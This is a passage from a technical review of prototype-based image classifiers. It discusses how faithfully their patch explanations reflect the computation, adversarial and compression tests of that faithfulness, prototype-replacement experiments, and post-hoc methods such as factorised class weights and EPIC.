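| Network, backbone and data | Enlargement | SmoothGrad | PRP |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProtoPNet, VGG-19, cropped CUB | 74.0% | 68.0% | 69.5% |
| ProtoPNet, ResNet-50, cropped CUB | 71.0% | 66.0% | 60.5% |
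| ProtoPNet, ResNet-50, Stanford Cars | 88.0% | 70.5% | 68.0% |
| ProtoTree, ResNet-50, CUB | 95.0% | 82.0% | 65.0% |
| ProtoTree, ResNet-50, Stanford Cars | 90.5% | 84.0% | 71.0% |

Enlargement came last in every row. For ProtoTree on CUB, masking the pixels that enlargement ranked highest hardly changed the score. The gap is smallest for ProtoPNet on CUB, probably because the bird fills most of a cropped photograph, so even a poor guess at the matched pixels lands on the bird.

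The test may exaggerate the advantage of SmoothGrad and PRP because they select scattered pixels, whereas enlargement selects a compact area. Masking scattered pixels may disturb a network more than masking a compact area of the same total size. Xu-Darme and colleagues smoothed the SmoothGrad and PRP maps with a 5 × 5 filter, which should reduce this effect but not remove it. Masking randomly scattered pixels inside the box would show how large the effect is.

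They also used PRP to mask up to 10% of the pixels in the training photographs that the prototypes come from. For ProtoPNet with ResNet-50, the similarity score fell below a fifth of its original value before 2% of the pixels were masked. For ProtoTree, and for ProtoPNet with VGG-19, this took about 7%. A score can therefore depend heavily on a small area even when the receptive field is the whole image. VGG-19 has a smaller receptive field than ResNet-50, but more pixels had to be masked to get the same drop, so the size of the receptive field is a poor guide to how concentrated the evidence is.

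### Background that was not there

Inaccurate boxes can make a network seem to rely on background when it doesn't. Xu-Darme and colleagues checked this using the outlines of the birds in CUB, counting a patch as background if less than 5% of its most important pixels lay on the bird. With enlargement, 35.4% of ProtoTree's prototypes and 51.9% of the matched patches in test photographs were background. With SmoothGrad, the figures were 8.7% and 14.5%. With PRP, they were 0.5% (a single prototype) and 0.5%.

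Background prototypes such as the green leaf in Nauta and colleagues' tree may therefore be rarer than the pictures suggest. The 5% threshold is lenient, though, because a patch with 90% of its important pixels on a branch still counts as bird. The choice of method also made much less difference for ProtoPNet. With VGG-19, 23.3% of the test patches were background by enlargement and 16.6% by PRP, so most of the background matches were real. Enlargement can also hide a bias. Xu-Darme and colleagues cite earlier work by Gautam and colleagues in which it hid a network's reliance on an artefact, such as a watermark, that occurred mainly in one class.

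These results show that ProtoPNet's explanations are only partly ante-hoc. The similarities and weights are ante-hoc, but the box is post-hoc, since a different method would move it without changing the prediction. *Comprehensive Evaluation of Prototype Neural Networks* calls the visualisation post-hoc and replaces enlargement with PRP for all its models. PRP and SmoothGrad are saliency methods, which prototype networks were meant to make unnecessary. Xu-Darme and colleagues conclude that these networks are not really explainable by design. That conclusion is too strong for the arithmetic, which remains exact, but it is fair for the claim users care about most, that this wing looks like that wing.

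### Changing only the pixels outside the box

If the box contains all the evidence for a match, changing pixels outside it should not affect the similarity score. Sacha, Jura and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Interpretability Benchmark for Evaluating Spatial Misalignment of Prototypical Parts Explanations*, using CUB and ResNet-34 backbones. For each test photograph, they took the prototype with the highest similarity and drew its box at the 90th percentile, which gives a larger box than ProtoPNet's usual 95th. They then altered only the pixels outside the box to lower the similarity as much as possible, using 40 small gradient steps and a limit on the total change to any pixel.

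They measured how far the box moved and how much of the similarity was lost. If b is the original box, b′ the box after the alteration, and g and g′ the similarities before and after, then

location change = 1 − (area of b ∩ b′) / (area of b ∪ b′)

activation change = (g − g′) / g

Both are zero for a perfectly aligned explanation. The last two columns of the table give results for networks that Sacha and colleagues trained to reduce the problem.

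| Network | Location change | Activation change | Accuracy before and after | Activation change, retrained | Accuracy before and after, retrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProtoPNet | 24.0% | 23.7% | 76.4%, 68.2% | 1.7% | 76.5%, 74.0% |
| TesNet | 16.0% | 3.4% | 81.6%, 75.8% | 0.1% | 82.6%, 81.5% |
| ProtoPool | 31.8% | 11.2% | 80.8%, 76.0% | 8.4% | 81.2%, 77.4% |
| ProtoTree | 27.7% | 6.5% | 82.5%, 70.4% | 1.7% | 82.9%, 78.0% |

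ProtoPNet's highest similarity fell by almost a quarter, although every pixel in the box stayed the same. With a VGG-16 backbone, which has a narrower receptive field, it fell by only 7.0%. ProtoTree lost little similarity but the most accuracy, presumably because taking one wrong branch in the tree leads to a different set of leaves.

The activation change also depends on the similarity formula, so it does not compare designs fairly. Suppose an alteration raises the squared distance between a patch and a prototype from 0.01 to 0.02. ProtoPNet's logarithmic similarity falls from 4.61 to 3.93, or by 15%. For vectors of length 1 at the same distances, cosine similarity falls from 0.995 to 0.990, or by 0.5%. Sacha and colleagues suspect that TesNet's good result comes mainly from its similarity function, because removing its special loss terms made no clear difference. TesNet also does better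 on location and accuracy, but by a smaller margin.

The alterations are also a worst case, because the program searches for the changes that lower the score most. An ordinary change of background is unlikely to lower it as much. The experiment shows that pixels outside the box can matter, but not how much they matter in a typical photograph.

The retraining passes each photograph through the network a second time, with everything outside one prototype's marked region blacked out, and penalises any difference between the two activation maps. It also covers random rectangles in half the training photographs with grey or noise. Covering rectangles alone reduced ProtoPNet's activation change to 5.0%, and accuracy on unaltered photographs rose to 78.6%. The second pass lengthens training by about 40%.

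*Comprehensive Evaluation of Prototype Neural Networks* applies a milder version of the test to PRP, adding random noise outside the region that PRP marks instead of searching for the most damaging change. PRP's regions captured the evidence best for PIP-Net, less well for ProtoPNet and least reliably for ProtoPool. All three networks had ResNet-50 backbones, so the receptive field cannot explain the differences. Better saliency methods therefore show the matched pixels more accurately, but they may not show all of them.

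### Narrowing the receptive field

Carmichael and colleagues changed the network instead of the visualization. Their PixPNet uses only the earlier layers of a standard backbone, before the receptive field grows too wide. An algorithm computes the exact receptive field of each latent patch, and the user sees that whole region. Each heatmap pixel takes the highest similarity among the latent patches whose receptive fields contain it.

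VGG-13, cut off after its fourth pooling layer, has fields of 76 × 76 pixels, a third of the photograph's width. On uncropped CUB photographs, accuracy rises with the size of the field:

| Backbone | Average receptive field | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| VGG-13, to fourth pooling layer | 9.7% | 75.3% |
| VGG-16, to fourth pooling layer | 15.7% | 76.4% |
| VGG-19, to fourth pooling layer | 22.8% | 77.1% |
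| VGG-16, to fifth pooling layer | 52.5% | 79.8% |
| VGG-19, to fifth pooling layer | 70.4% | 80.1% |
| ResNeXt, to third stage | 100% | 81.8% |

Carmichael and colleagues say that PixPNet localises to parts without sacrificing accuracy. In the table, however, accuracy is 6.4 points lower with the narrowest receptive field than with the widest, although the backbones also differ in other ways. The most accurate version has a field that covers the whole image, so its latent patches are no more local than those of ProtoPNet. The versions with fields below a quarter of the image do compare parts, and their accuracy is 75% to 77%.

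Carmichael and colleagues tested the heatmaps by starting from random pixels and restoring the photograph in the order given by the heatmap until the original similarity returned. For VGG-16 cut at the fourth pooling layer, this took 7.0% of the pixels with the exact receptive fields and 35.5% with enlargement. VGG-19 cut at the same layer needed 21.4% and 99.9%. The exact fields do better partly by construction, because restoring the whole receptive field of a latent patch must restore its vector, so the test is more informative about the other methods. With a ResNet-50 cut at its third stage, PRP needed all the pixels and enlargement needed 97.8%. PRP did well in the deletion test because it finds pixels whose removal makes the score collapse, but those pixels may not be enough to produce the score.

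*ProtoMask* (Meinert, Schlinge and colleagues, 2025) restricts the pixels available for each comparison before they enter the backbone. SAM 2, a general-purpose segmentation program, divides the photograph into regions, and the network processes a separate crop around each one, so a prototype's similarity score depends on a single crop. On CUB, ProtoMask reached 73.0% accuracy, compared with 68.6% for a ProtoPNet that Meinert and colleagues trained in the same, deliberately untuned way.

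The crops often show much of the bird rather than a part. The regions that PRP marked within them covered 42.6% of the bird on average, compared with 10.1% for ProtoPNet. ProtoMask's prototypes were also less consistent in marking the same body parts, scoring 6.1% compared with 47.1% for ProtoPNet. Meinert and colleagues blame the segmentation, which rarely divides two birds of a species in the same way.

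### Transformer backbones

Attention lets every token draw on the whole image from the first layer, so a transformer has no early layers limited to small regions. In *Keeping Parts Honest*, Tomczyk, Collyer-Hoar and Williams (2026) measured the consequences with an isolation test, passing each region named in the explanation through the transformer without the tokens of any other patch. If the explanation is complete, accuracy should not drop. They then retrained the last layers under the same restriction, because the networks had never processed isolated regions during training.

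| Network | Accuracy on CUB | Regions isolated | Isolated and retrained |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProtoPNet with a transformer | 82.9% | 42.6% | 54.3% |
| ProtoPFormer | 84.0% | 35.7% | 43.1% |
| ProtoViT | 82.5% | 0.7% | 15.4% |

Guessing among 200 species would give 0.5% accuracy. ProtoViT's accuracy fell so sharply partly because its regions are small, with at most four squares for each prototype. With larger regions from Tomczyk and colleagues' own model, it reached 44.8%.

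In a second test, they left the network unchanged and replaced the pixels of one region with the image's mean colour. In the three networks, that region still retained 82% to 84% of its original evidence, which must have come largely from elsewhere in the photograph. A scoring formula that gives every patch a high minimum score could produce similar numbers. However, Tomczyk and colleagues' own model retained 86.0% with normal attention and 5.9% when it processed each part separately, so attention is the cause in at least that model.

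That model, IsoPartFormer, divides the bird into six parts and encodes each part alone. It also encodes pairs of parts and lists the points for each pair separately, to preserve information about how parts combine. The class score is the exact sum of these points. On CUB it reached 91.9% accuracy, compared with 92.6% for the same model with normal attention. The rank correlation between the points credited to a part and the effect of removing that part was 0.94, whereas none of the other models exceeded 0.34.

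This loss of accuracy is much smaller than PixPNet's, but IsoPartFormer starts from a far larger pretrained backbone. Its guarantee also covers only the steps after the parts are outlined, and the outlines come from features computed on the whole bird. The pixels credited in the new photograph are exact, but the link to the training images is looser than in ProtoPNet because the prototypes are learned vectors, illustrated for the user by the closest training examples of the same part.

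Transformers do not ease the problem, but it is unknown whether they make it worse than a ResNet does. Tomczyk and colleagues tested only transformers, and *Comprehensive Evaluation of Prototype Neural Networks* excluded transformers, partly for lack of visualisation methods. Replacing a region with its mean colour works for any backbone, so running the same test on both could show which is worse.

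## When the network and a person disagree about similarity

Even an exact outline of the matched pixels would not tell the user what the two patches have in common. Two wings can match in colour, shape or texture, or in a detail too faint for a person to see. The display leaves the user to look at both patches and guess the reason. Hoffmann, Fanconi and colleagues (2021), in *This Looks Like That... Does it?*, argue that this works only if a condition holds in both directions:

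ProtoPNet gives two patches a high similarity score ⇔ the two patches look alike to a person

They derive the condition from how people explain similarity judgements to each other. One person can explain a similarity to another by pointing at two wings because both find the wings similar for the same reasons. If the network's reasons differ, the user would have to make sense of the feature vectors themselves, which come from a backbone that nobody can interpret.

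No classifier could meet the condition literally, because similarity comes in degrees and people disagree about it. The condition is more useful for distinguishing two kinds of failure. In the first, patches that look different score high, so the user sees an absurd match and may become suspicious. In the second, the score depends on something invisible, so patches that look alike can score low, and the user gets no warning from a display of matching heads.

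### A head that matches a stomach

Hoffmann and colleagues trained ProtoPNets on CUB with three backbones: ResNet-18, ResNet-34 and VGG-19. They took a correctly classified photograph and one of its best-matching prototypes, such as a head that matched the bird's head, and searched for noise that would move the match elsewhere. If S is the set of grid positions where the prototype matched and T the set where it should match instead, the search maximises

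(average similarity over T) − (average similarity over S)

while changing no colour value by more than 8/255. Colour values run from 0 to 255, so the limit is 8 steps, or about 3% of the range, which people can barely see. The noise covered only the relevant patches, not the whole photograph.

In one example, the head prototype then matched the bird's stomach and scored higher there than it had on the head. The network still classified all the altered photographs correctly. ProtoPNet ignores where a match lies, so a match on the stomach adds as much to the species' score as an equally strong match on the head.

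The researchers tested the noise on 200 correctly classified test photographs, using the five highest-scoring prototypes for each. They counted a success if at least one of the five scored higher at a new position than at its old one, which happened for 99.5% of the photographs with ResNet-18 and 93.0% with ResNet-34. This criterion is lenient, since one prototype in five is enough and the new position may be right next to the old one. But the results do show that a high score doesn't guarantee a resemblance that a person can see.

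The noise is a worst case, and an accidental disturbance is very unlikely to have the same effect. The weakness lies more in the backbone than in the prototypes. When Hoffmann and colleagues aimed noise of the same size at the label instead, the accuracy of both networks fell to zero. Zheng, Fernandes and Prakash (2019), in *Analyzing the Interpretability Robustness of Self-Explaining Models*, had already found a similar problem in the 2018 network by Oscar Li and co-authors, whose prototypes represent whole images. In one case, the closest prototype to a picture of the digit 2 was a 2, at a distance of 0.23. After the attack, the closest was a 0, at 0.94, but the network still labelled the picture 2. The weights applied after the comparison were fixed, so the attack must have changed the features.

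Post-hoc explanations can be manipulated too. *Adversarial attacks and defenses in explainable artificial intelligence* (2023), a survey by Baniecki and Biecek, includes a photograph that a classifier still labels "dog" after an invisible change, even though the explanation changes drastically. One defence is to average several explanation methods, which is harder to manipulate than Guided Backprop alone. If a prototype network did this, its explanation would no longer show what it computed. But its own explanation stays faithful under attack. ProtoPNet really did match a head with a stomach, and a user who sees that match has good reason to distrust the result.

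Adversarial training, which adds such noise to the photographs during training, reduced the attack's success rate to 34.0% with ResNet-18 and 27.0% with ResNet-34. However, accuracy on ordinary photographs fell from 75.8% to 56.3% with ResNet-18 and from 79.6% to 58.8% with ResNet-34. Hoffmann and colleagues used a fast version of the method for only ten epochs, so more careful training might reduce accuracy less, but few users would give up about 20 points of accuracy for more stable explanations.

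### When the compression disappears

Hoffmann and colleagues' second test doesn't involve an adversary. They chose 100 of the 200 bird species at random and compressed the training photographs of those species as JPEGs at 20% quality. JPEG compression makes image files smaller by discarding detail that people hardly notice, and it leaves faint traces in the picture. A similar difference between classes could arise by accident if their photographs came from different sources, such as hospitals with different scanners.

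After training, the researchers took compressed test photographs that the network classified correctly and noted the highest-scoring prototype for each. They then gave the network the original, uncompressed photographs. These look almost the same to a person, but in their examples the similarity scores fell sharply. The scores also did not all fall in proportion. When the researchers compared the 75 highest-scoring prototypes for one photograph per backbone, the leading ones generally changed without the compression.

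The table gives accuracy on CUB. "Matching compression" means that the test photographs of the 100 chosen species are compressed as in training.

| Backbone | Ordinary training, original photographs | Half the species compressed, matching compression | Half the species compressed, original photographs | Random compression, original photographs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 75.8% | 80.2% | 44.8% | 76.3% |
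| ResNet-34 | 79.6% | 82.1% | 46.1% | 77.7% |
| VGG-19 | 76.4% | 81.1% | 49.6% | 76.3% |

These figures are stronger evidence than the individual examples. The test photographs of the other 100 species are the same in the second and third columns, so the whole drop comes from the compressed species. Since each half has roughly the same number of test photographs, accuracy on the compressed species must have fallen by about 71 points with ResNet-18, 72 with ResNet-34 and 63 with VGG-19. With matching compression, the networks also did 2.6 to 4.7 points better than ordinary ProtoPNets, presumably because the traces narrow the choice from 200 species to 100.

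Any classifier might learn such a useful clue, but ProtoPNet's explanation hides it, because the user sees one bird's head beside another and concludes that the network matched them as heads. This is worse in practice than the stomach example, where the match at least looks wrong. Hoffmann and colleagues worry most about medical images, where people are less able to judge which patterns should match. However, their networks learned from data in which compression predicted the species, so the test does not show that an ordinary ProtoPNet would react as strongly.

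Disagreements also occur without noise or compression. Elhadri and colleagues reproduce a ProtoTree explanation in which pairs of patches that may look quite different to a person have similarity scores between 0.960 and 0.993.

To address the compression problem, Hoffmann and colleagues tried data augmentation, compressing each training photograph with a probability of 50%. The similarity scores then differed much less between the two versions of a photograph, but still differed somewhat. Hoffmann and colleagues say that their countermeasures reduce accuracy, but whether augmentation does so depends on the comparison. On photographs with matching compression, accuracy was 5.5 to 6.5 points lower than for the networks that could use compression as a clue. Compared with ordinary training on the original photographs, it was 1.9 points lower with ResNet-34 and about the same or slightly higher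 with the other two. Augmentation therefore loses little accuracy compared with ordinary training, but it only helps people who already suspect that compression is affecting the scores.

### Tying together two views of one patch

PIP-Net applies the same idea more broadly, using an alignment loss that ties two altered versions of a patch to the same prototype. This addresses one direction of Hoffmann and colleagues' condition, that patches which look alike should score alike, at least for the kinds of alteration used in training. The loss seems to work, since *Comprehensive Evaluation of Prototype Neural Networks* found that PIP-Net's prototypes were the most stable in both location and activation under small image changes.

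More stable explanations do not always bring more stable predictions. In the same comparison, pruning ProtoPNet made its prototype rankings slightly steadier on birds and cars but did not make its classifications more robust. The stability of explanations also depends on the backbone. Janusz and colleagues, who call this kind of instability one of the most critical limitations of prototype networks, tested ProtoQuant using Sacha and colleagues' measure of activation change, which was 0.07 with a small transformer and 6.80 with a convolutional backbone.

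The alignment loss does not directly separate patches that look different. *Personalized Interpretability* (2025) reports that users often come across PIP-Net prototypes with no clear meaning, because the ten example patches for each one show several different things. Its method, YoursProtoP, uses user feedback to split such prototypes into separate concepts.

### Birds classified by car parts

Baniecki and Biecek (2025), in *Birds look like cars*, tested whether a network needs sensible prototypes to be accurate. They trained ProtoViT, the transformer network with up to four vectors per prototype, on CUB. They then replaced each prototype with the most similar part of any photograph in Stanford Cars, as measured by the network's own features, and refitted the last layer. For comparison, they did the same with 2,044 photographs of 13 bird species that are not in CUB. The table gives the average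 accuracy on CUB over five runs:

| Backbone | Prototypes from CUB | Prototypes from other bird species | Prototypes from cars |
|---|---|---|---|
| CaiT-XXS-24 | 87.2% | 85.6% | 85.7% |
| DeiT-Small | 86.1% | 84.2% | 83.6% |
| DeiT-Tiny | 84.5% | 79.7% | 77.8% |

With the best backbone, using car parts as prototypes for classifying birds lowered accuracy by 1.5 points, and they worked as well as parts of unfamiliar birds. In one explanation, the network matched the eye of a least auklet to a car's headlight with a similarity score of 3.23 out of 4. It also matched black wings to black car doors and blue feathers to blue paintwork.

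A likely reason is that prototypes can act as landmarks. A sailor can work out a ship's position from its distances to several landmarks, whether they are churches or lighthouses. In the same way, similarity scores for 2,000 fixed vectors give a lot of information about where a patch lies in feature space, and the last layer can learn which combinations of scores belong to which species. Baniecki and Biecek's results fit this account, since accuracy fell as they replaced more prototypes, and refitting the last layer recovered much of the loss.

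High accuracy is therefore no evidence that a network's prototypes are meaningful bird parts, though this doesn't mean that any vectors would do equally well. Baniecki and Biecek chose the closest car part for each prototype, so the new vectors stayed as near to the old ones as the car photographs allowed. When they instead used car photographs for the projection step during training, accuracy was 9 to 16 points lower than with bird prototypes. Replacing the prototypes with random vectors would show how much the accuracy depends on this closeness.

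The experiment also does not show that an untampered ProtoViT compares birds with anything other than birds. Its projection step takes each prototype from a photograph of the right species, and the car version had to be made by someone with full access to the model. The car version's explanations are faithful, because it does compare birds with headlights. A user who saw the whole car would notice the problem at once, but Baniecki and Biecek warn that a user who saw only a small patch might not. They conclude that prototype networks are at most explainable, not interpretable. That conclusion goes further than their evidence, which shows that a network can work without meaningful prototypes but not how often ordinary prototypes lack meaning.

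Baniecki and Biecek also note that nobody can replace prototypes this way in PIP-Net, because it has no projection step. But PIP-Net's example patches play no part in its predictions, so searching a collection of car photographs for examples would change the whole display without affecting accuracy. More generally, they found that deliberately manipulated models can show reassuring explanations for wrong predictions.

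### Letting people remove prototypes

If a person can see that a prototype is wrong, the obvious remedy is to delete it. Bontempelli, Giunchiglia and colleagues (2022), in *Concept-level Debugging of Part-Prototype Networks*, developed a more thorough method called ProtoPDebug. For each prototype, the user sees the training photographs that match it best and marks any patch that shows something irrelevant, such as a branch or a stretch of sky. The program adds this patch to a list F(y) of forbidden patches for class y. It then retrains the network with an additional cost:

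forgetting loss = (1/K) Σ over classes y of [ max over p in P(y) and f in F(y) of sim(f, p) ]

where K is the number of classes and P(y) contains the prototypes of class y. The loss is high if any prototype of a class still resembles a forbidden patch. A companion loss keeps prototypes close to patches that the user has approved.

In a later version of the paper, Bontempelli and colleagues explain why deleting a prototype is not enough. If the whole network is then retrained, another prototype can learn the same clue. If only the last layer is retrained, the remaining prototypes may be too poor to classify well, because the network had relied mainly on the deleted one.

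In a test on five bird species with especially misleading backgrounds, ProtoPDebug raised the average F1 score from 0.56 to 0.62. F1 combines precision and recall, and a perfect classifier scores 1. The share of prototype activation on relevant pixels rose from 68% to 88%. Correcting one mistake sometimes exposed another. After the user forbade the branches behind one species, its prototype moved to a chain, which took a second round of corrections to remove. On chest X-rays for COVID-19, where training and test images came from different collections, F1 rose from 0.26 to 0.54, a large improvement but still far from good enough for a diagnosis.

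Retraining after every round is slow. Donnelly, McTavish and colleagues (2025), in *Rashomon Sets for Prototypical-Part Networks*, avoid it by fixing the backbone and the prototypes and working out in advance which last-layer weights are nearly as good as the best ones. If w* is the best set of weights, L* its loss and θ the highest loss they accept, the acceptable weights w approximately satisfy

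L* + ½ (w − w*)ᵀ H (w − w*) ≤ θ

where H contains the second derivatives of the loss at w*. These weights fill an ellipsoid, a stretched sphere in many dimensions. Removing prototype j means requiring its weight to be zero, and the program only has to find where that flat slice cuts the ellipsoid. If the slice misses it, the program warns the user that the network cannot do without the prototype.

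Thirty-one people recruited online tested the method on a network trained on photographs of 100 bird species, to which coloured squares had been added, a different colour for each species. They were asked to remove the prototypes that showed squares, and each removed 81 on average. The computation took 2.1 minutes per person, compared with 93.7 for ProtoPDebug, and accuracy fell by 0.5 points. ProtoPDebug raised accuracy by 0.8 points on average, but its results varied far more from one person's choices to another's.

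The warning was useful for a skin lesion classifier. Donnelly and colleagues removed 9 of its 21 prototypes, and accuracy rose from 70.4% to 71.0%. The program warned against removing a tenth, which also seemed to show something irrelevant. When they removed it anyway, accuracy fell to 57.9%. Bontempelli and colleagues were therefore right, in this case, to worry that the remaining prototypes might be weak. The user has to either keep a prototype that looks wrong or accept a much less accurate network.

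Both methods rely on people seeing what is wrong. A coloured square is easy to spot, but traces of JPEG compression are not, so someone checking Hoffmann and colleagues' networks would see prototypes of bird heads and probably approve them.

### Named concepts in place of patches

Baniecki and Biecek suggest concept bottleneck models for applications where security matters. Such a model first predicts named concepts, such as "black wing" or "hooked beak", then computes the label from these predictions alone. People label the concepts in the training images, so the user doesn't have to guess what two patches have in common. The model also has no projection step in which someone could replace prototypes with car parts. If it relies on the wrong concept, that concept's name appears in the explanation.

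These models need concept labels for training, which few datasets have, although newer methods generate the list of concepts automatically. The concept names also don't show how the network detects each concept. An opaque backbone still computes the score for "black wing", and if black wings appeared more often in compressed photographs than in others, traces of compression could raise that score. Baniecki and Biecek cite research on how small input changes affect concept models, as well as proposals to use adversarial training for them. Users also lose the training patches, so they can read that the network detected a black wing but can't see which birds it resembles.

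## Adding training-patch explanations to a finished classifier

Matching networks and concept bottleneck models both require building a new classifier. Two post-hoc methods now show training patches for an existing classifier without changing its predictions. Users therefore can no longer tell from a display of matching patches whether the network reached its label by matching. Both methods apply to networks that end in average pooling and a single layer of class weights.

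### An ordinary classifier as a prototype network

In such a network, averaging the latent patches and then multiplying by the class weights gives the same result as multiplying first and then averaging. If w(c) is the weight vector of class c and zᵢ are the 49 latent patches, then

S(c) = w(c) · (1/49) Σᵢ zᵢ = (1/49) Σᵢ w(c) · zᵢ

In *Post-hoc Self-explanation of CNNs*, Boubekki and Clemmensen (2026) conclude from this that every such classifier is already a prototype model. Each class has one prototype, its weight vector, and the dot product measures similarity.

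The theorem is correct but doesn't help a user much, because a class's weight vector doesn't have to resemble any photograph of that class. Training only requires the vector to separate the class from the others. On CUB, the cosine similarity between a class's weight vector and the pooled features of its photographs averages 0.51, an angle of about 59 degrees.

Boubekki and Clemmensen also test an existing remedy, which groups the pooled features of each class into clusters and uses the cluster centres as prototypes. The centres lie much closer to the data than the weight vectors do, and with one centre per class the average cosine similarity rises to 0.93. However, the network now predicts the class of the nearest centre, so it is a different classifier and only approximates the predictions that the weight vectors reproduce exactly. With five centres per class, its accuracy on CUB is 78.6%,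 compared with 79.1% for the original.

### Factorising the class weights

Tan, Zhou and Chen (2024), in *Post-hoc Part-prototype Networks*, start with vectors that fit the data and then correct them until they reproduce the predictions. For a class with weight vector v, they proceed as follows:

1. They stack the latent patches of the class's training images into a table F, with one row per patch, and approximate it by a product E · P in which no entry is negative. The k rows of P are the initial prototypes p₁ to pₖ, and E records how much of each prototype every patch contains.
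2. They find the multiples α₁ to αₖ for which α₁p₁ + … + αₖpₖ comes closest to v.
3. They compute the residual R = v − Σᵢ αᵢpᵢ, divide it into k pieces r₁ to rₖ, and add one piece to each prototype.

The final prototypes, αᵢpᵢ + rᵢ, add up exactly to v, so the class score is a sum of k parts, each with its own heatmap.

The first step is non-negative matrix factorisation. Because it can only add prototypes, not subtract them, it tends to find parts of objects. On CUB, three prototypes per class correspond to the head, belly and wing. Using five adds the legs and breast, and using ten adds finer parts such as the throat and tail. Changing the number of prototypes doesn't require retraining the network.

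Suppose, for example, that v is (4, 1, 2), the head prototype is (1, 0, 0) and the wing prototype is (0, 1, 0). The best multiples are 4 and 1, which leave a residual of (0, 0, 2). Adding (0, 0, 1.5) to the head part and (0, 0, 0.5) to the wing part makes the two add up to v exactly. The third feature, which neither prototype contains, now counts partly as head and partly as wing.

Every split of the residual gives the same class score, so you can't tell from accuracy which split is right. Tan and colleagues choose the pieces so that the heatmap of each rᵢ on the training images matches the heatmap of pᵢ as closely as possible. In their tests, this worked much better than dividing the residual in proportion to the multiples. But the pieces may contain negative numbers, so the finished prototypes lose the add-only property that motivated the factorisation.

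Much of the classifier's accuracy depends on the residual. On ImageNet with a ResNet-34, accuracy without the residual was 16.4% with three prototypes per class and 28.4% with ten. Adding the residual restored the original 75.1%. The weight vector has 512 entries, and a weighted sum of three fixed vectors can seldom reproduce it. Much of what separates the 1,000 classes must therefore lie outside the parts that the factorisation found. The gap was smaller for a vision transformer, which reached 50.8% without the residual and 76.3% with it.

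Tan and colleagues evaluated the finished prototypes on CUB with two scores. Consistency is the share of prototypes that mark the same annotated body part across photographs, and stability is the share that still mark the same part after noise is added. With a ResNet-34, their method scored 62.3% for consistency and 79.5% for stability. ProtoPNet scored 15.1% and 53.8%, and TesNet, one of the best earlier networks, scored 53.3% and 65.4%. With VGG-19, however, the method's stability was 56.9%, below ProtoPNet's 60.4%. Both scores depend only on where the prototypes respond, so a prototype can do well on them while contributing little to the class score.

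The guarantee about predictions is also limited for vision transformers, which normally classify from a class token. That token has no positions among which to divide the score, so Tan and colleagues used the average of the other tokens instead. They therefore explained a modified classifier, with an accuracy of 76.3% rather than the 80.7% the class token gives.

### Separating the channels with EPIC

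Borycki, Trędowicz and colleagues (2025), in *EPIC*, leave the class weights whole and rearrange the features. A channel is one feature map of the backbone's last layer. In an ordinary network, a channel usually responds to a mixture of things, so the training images that activate it most strongly seem unrelated. EPIC mixes the channels into new ones that each respond to something more specific:

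1. It freezes the trained network and adds a square matrix U, which multiplies the feature vector at every grid position.
2. For each new channel, it finds the 100 training images with the highest total activation.
3. In each of these images, it takes the feature vector p at the position where channel k peaks and computes the channel's purity, pₖ / ‖p‖. Purity is 1 if every other channel is zero there.
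4. It adjusts U to raise the purity. Over 20 epochs, it selects the images again every two epochs and gradually reduces their number from 100 to five.
5. It multiplies the class weights A by the inverse of U, which cancels the change to the features.
6. For a new photograph, it multiplies each channel's average by its new weight for the predicted class. It then shows the channels with the largest products, each illustrated by training images with the active region marked.

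The predictions stay the same because averaging and matrix multiplication can change places:

A U⁻¹ · average(U z) = A U⁻¹ U · average(z) = A · average(z)

Suppose a network has two channels and a photograph has a single latent patch, (3, 4). With class weights (2, 1), the score is 2 × 3 + 1 × 4 = 10, and the purity of the second channel is 4/5 = 0.8. If the rows of U are (0.6, 0.8) and (−0.8, 0.6), the patch becomes (5, 0), and the purity of the first channel is 1. The class weights become (2, −1), and the score is still 2 × 5 − 1 × 0 = 10.

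Borycki and colleagues confirmed that rounding errors don't affect this. On ImageNet, a ResNet-50 scored 80.8% with and without EPIC. InfoDisent, an earlier method that also separates channels but retrains the head, reduced accuracy to 67.8%. On FunnyBirds, where a program can remove individual parts of a bird, EPIC matched the best result for a ResNet-50.

EPIC's results were weaker in a user study, in which sixty participants used its explanations of CUB photographs to judge whether the predicted label was right. They accepted 61.1% of the correct predictions and rejected 29.4% of the wrong ones. The results table lists 72.4% and 32.8% for Grad-CAM, but those figures seem to come from an earlier study with other participants. There is no evidence in these results that training patches helped people more than a heatmap did.

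The display also leaves out some evidence. EPIC treats a channel with a negative average as zero when it ranks the channels. If such a channel also has a negative weight, the product of the two is positive and raises the class score, but the user never sees this contribution.

### Whether these prototypes take part in the decision

Chen and colleagues object that prototypes found after training play no part in the model's computation. This is only partly true of EPIC and the factorised weights.

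The classifier gives the same labels when run in its rearranged form. Deleting a channel in that form changes the class score by exactly the amount EPIC computed for it. In the example with two channels, deleting the first lowers the score from 10 to 0. Removing everything in the direction (0.6, 0.8) from the original network's features would have the same effect. The contributions of the factorised prototypes also add up to the class score.

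This is more exact than ProtoPNet's display in one respect. Tan and colleagues point out that ProtoPNet's activation map colours many positions that have no effect on the score. If a map has four positions with the values 5, 3, 1 and 1, ProtoPNet uses only the 5. With average pooling, the score is 2.5 and each position contributes a quarter of its value. But this advantage applies only to grid positions, and mapping those positions to pixels has the same problems as before.

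However, the vectors are not the only possible explanation. In the same example, the original channels contribute 6 and 4 points, while EPIC's channels contribute 10 and 0. Both breakdowns are exact, and every other invertible matrix would give another. EPIC selects the one with the purest channels, which is sensible, but the classifier's predictions give no reason to prefer it. PIP-Net is less open to this problem because it takes each channel's maximum over all positions, so mixing its channels beforehand would change those maxima and could change the predictions.

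The objection is right that the training patches EPIC displays do not enter the class score. The patches influenced U, and therefore how EPIC divides the score, but replacing them in the finished display would change only the display. *ProDG* (Borycki, Trędowicz and colleagues, 2026) replaces them with generated images to explain classifiers whose training data is confidential. For each channel, it prompts an image generator with a class name, then adjusts the prompt to raise the channel's purity. The method uses no training photographs, and the class scores stay the same.

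Generated pictures are also less reliable than training patches as evidence about a channel. ProDG penalises prompts that move far from the class name, so a picture may look like a sensible object partly because the penalty kept its prompt close to that name.

The post-hoc methods have no stored training patch that the score depends on, such as a projected prototype in ProtoPNet. EPIC can correctly show that two patches both activate a channel strongly, but the classifier never compared them.

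Post-hoc methods are also limited to the features the network has already learned. Carretero and colleagues make this point about EPIC and the factorisation, and Tan and colleagues accept it for their own method. If the backbone doesn't represent a bird's legs separately, rearranging the last layer won't isolate them.

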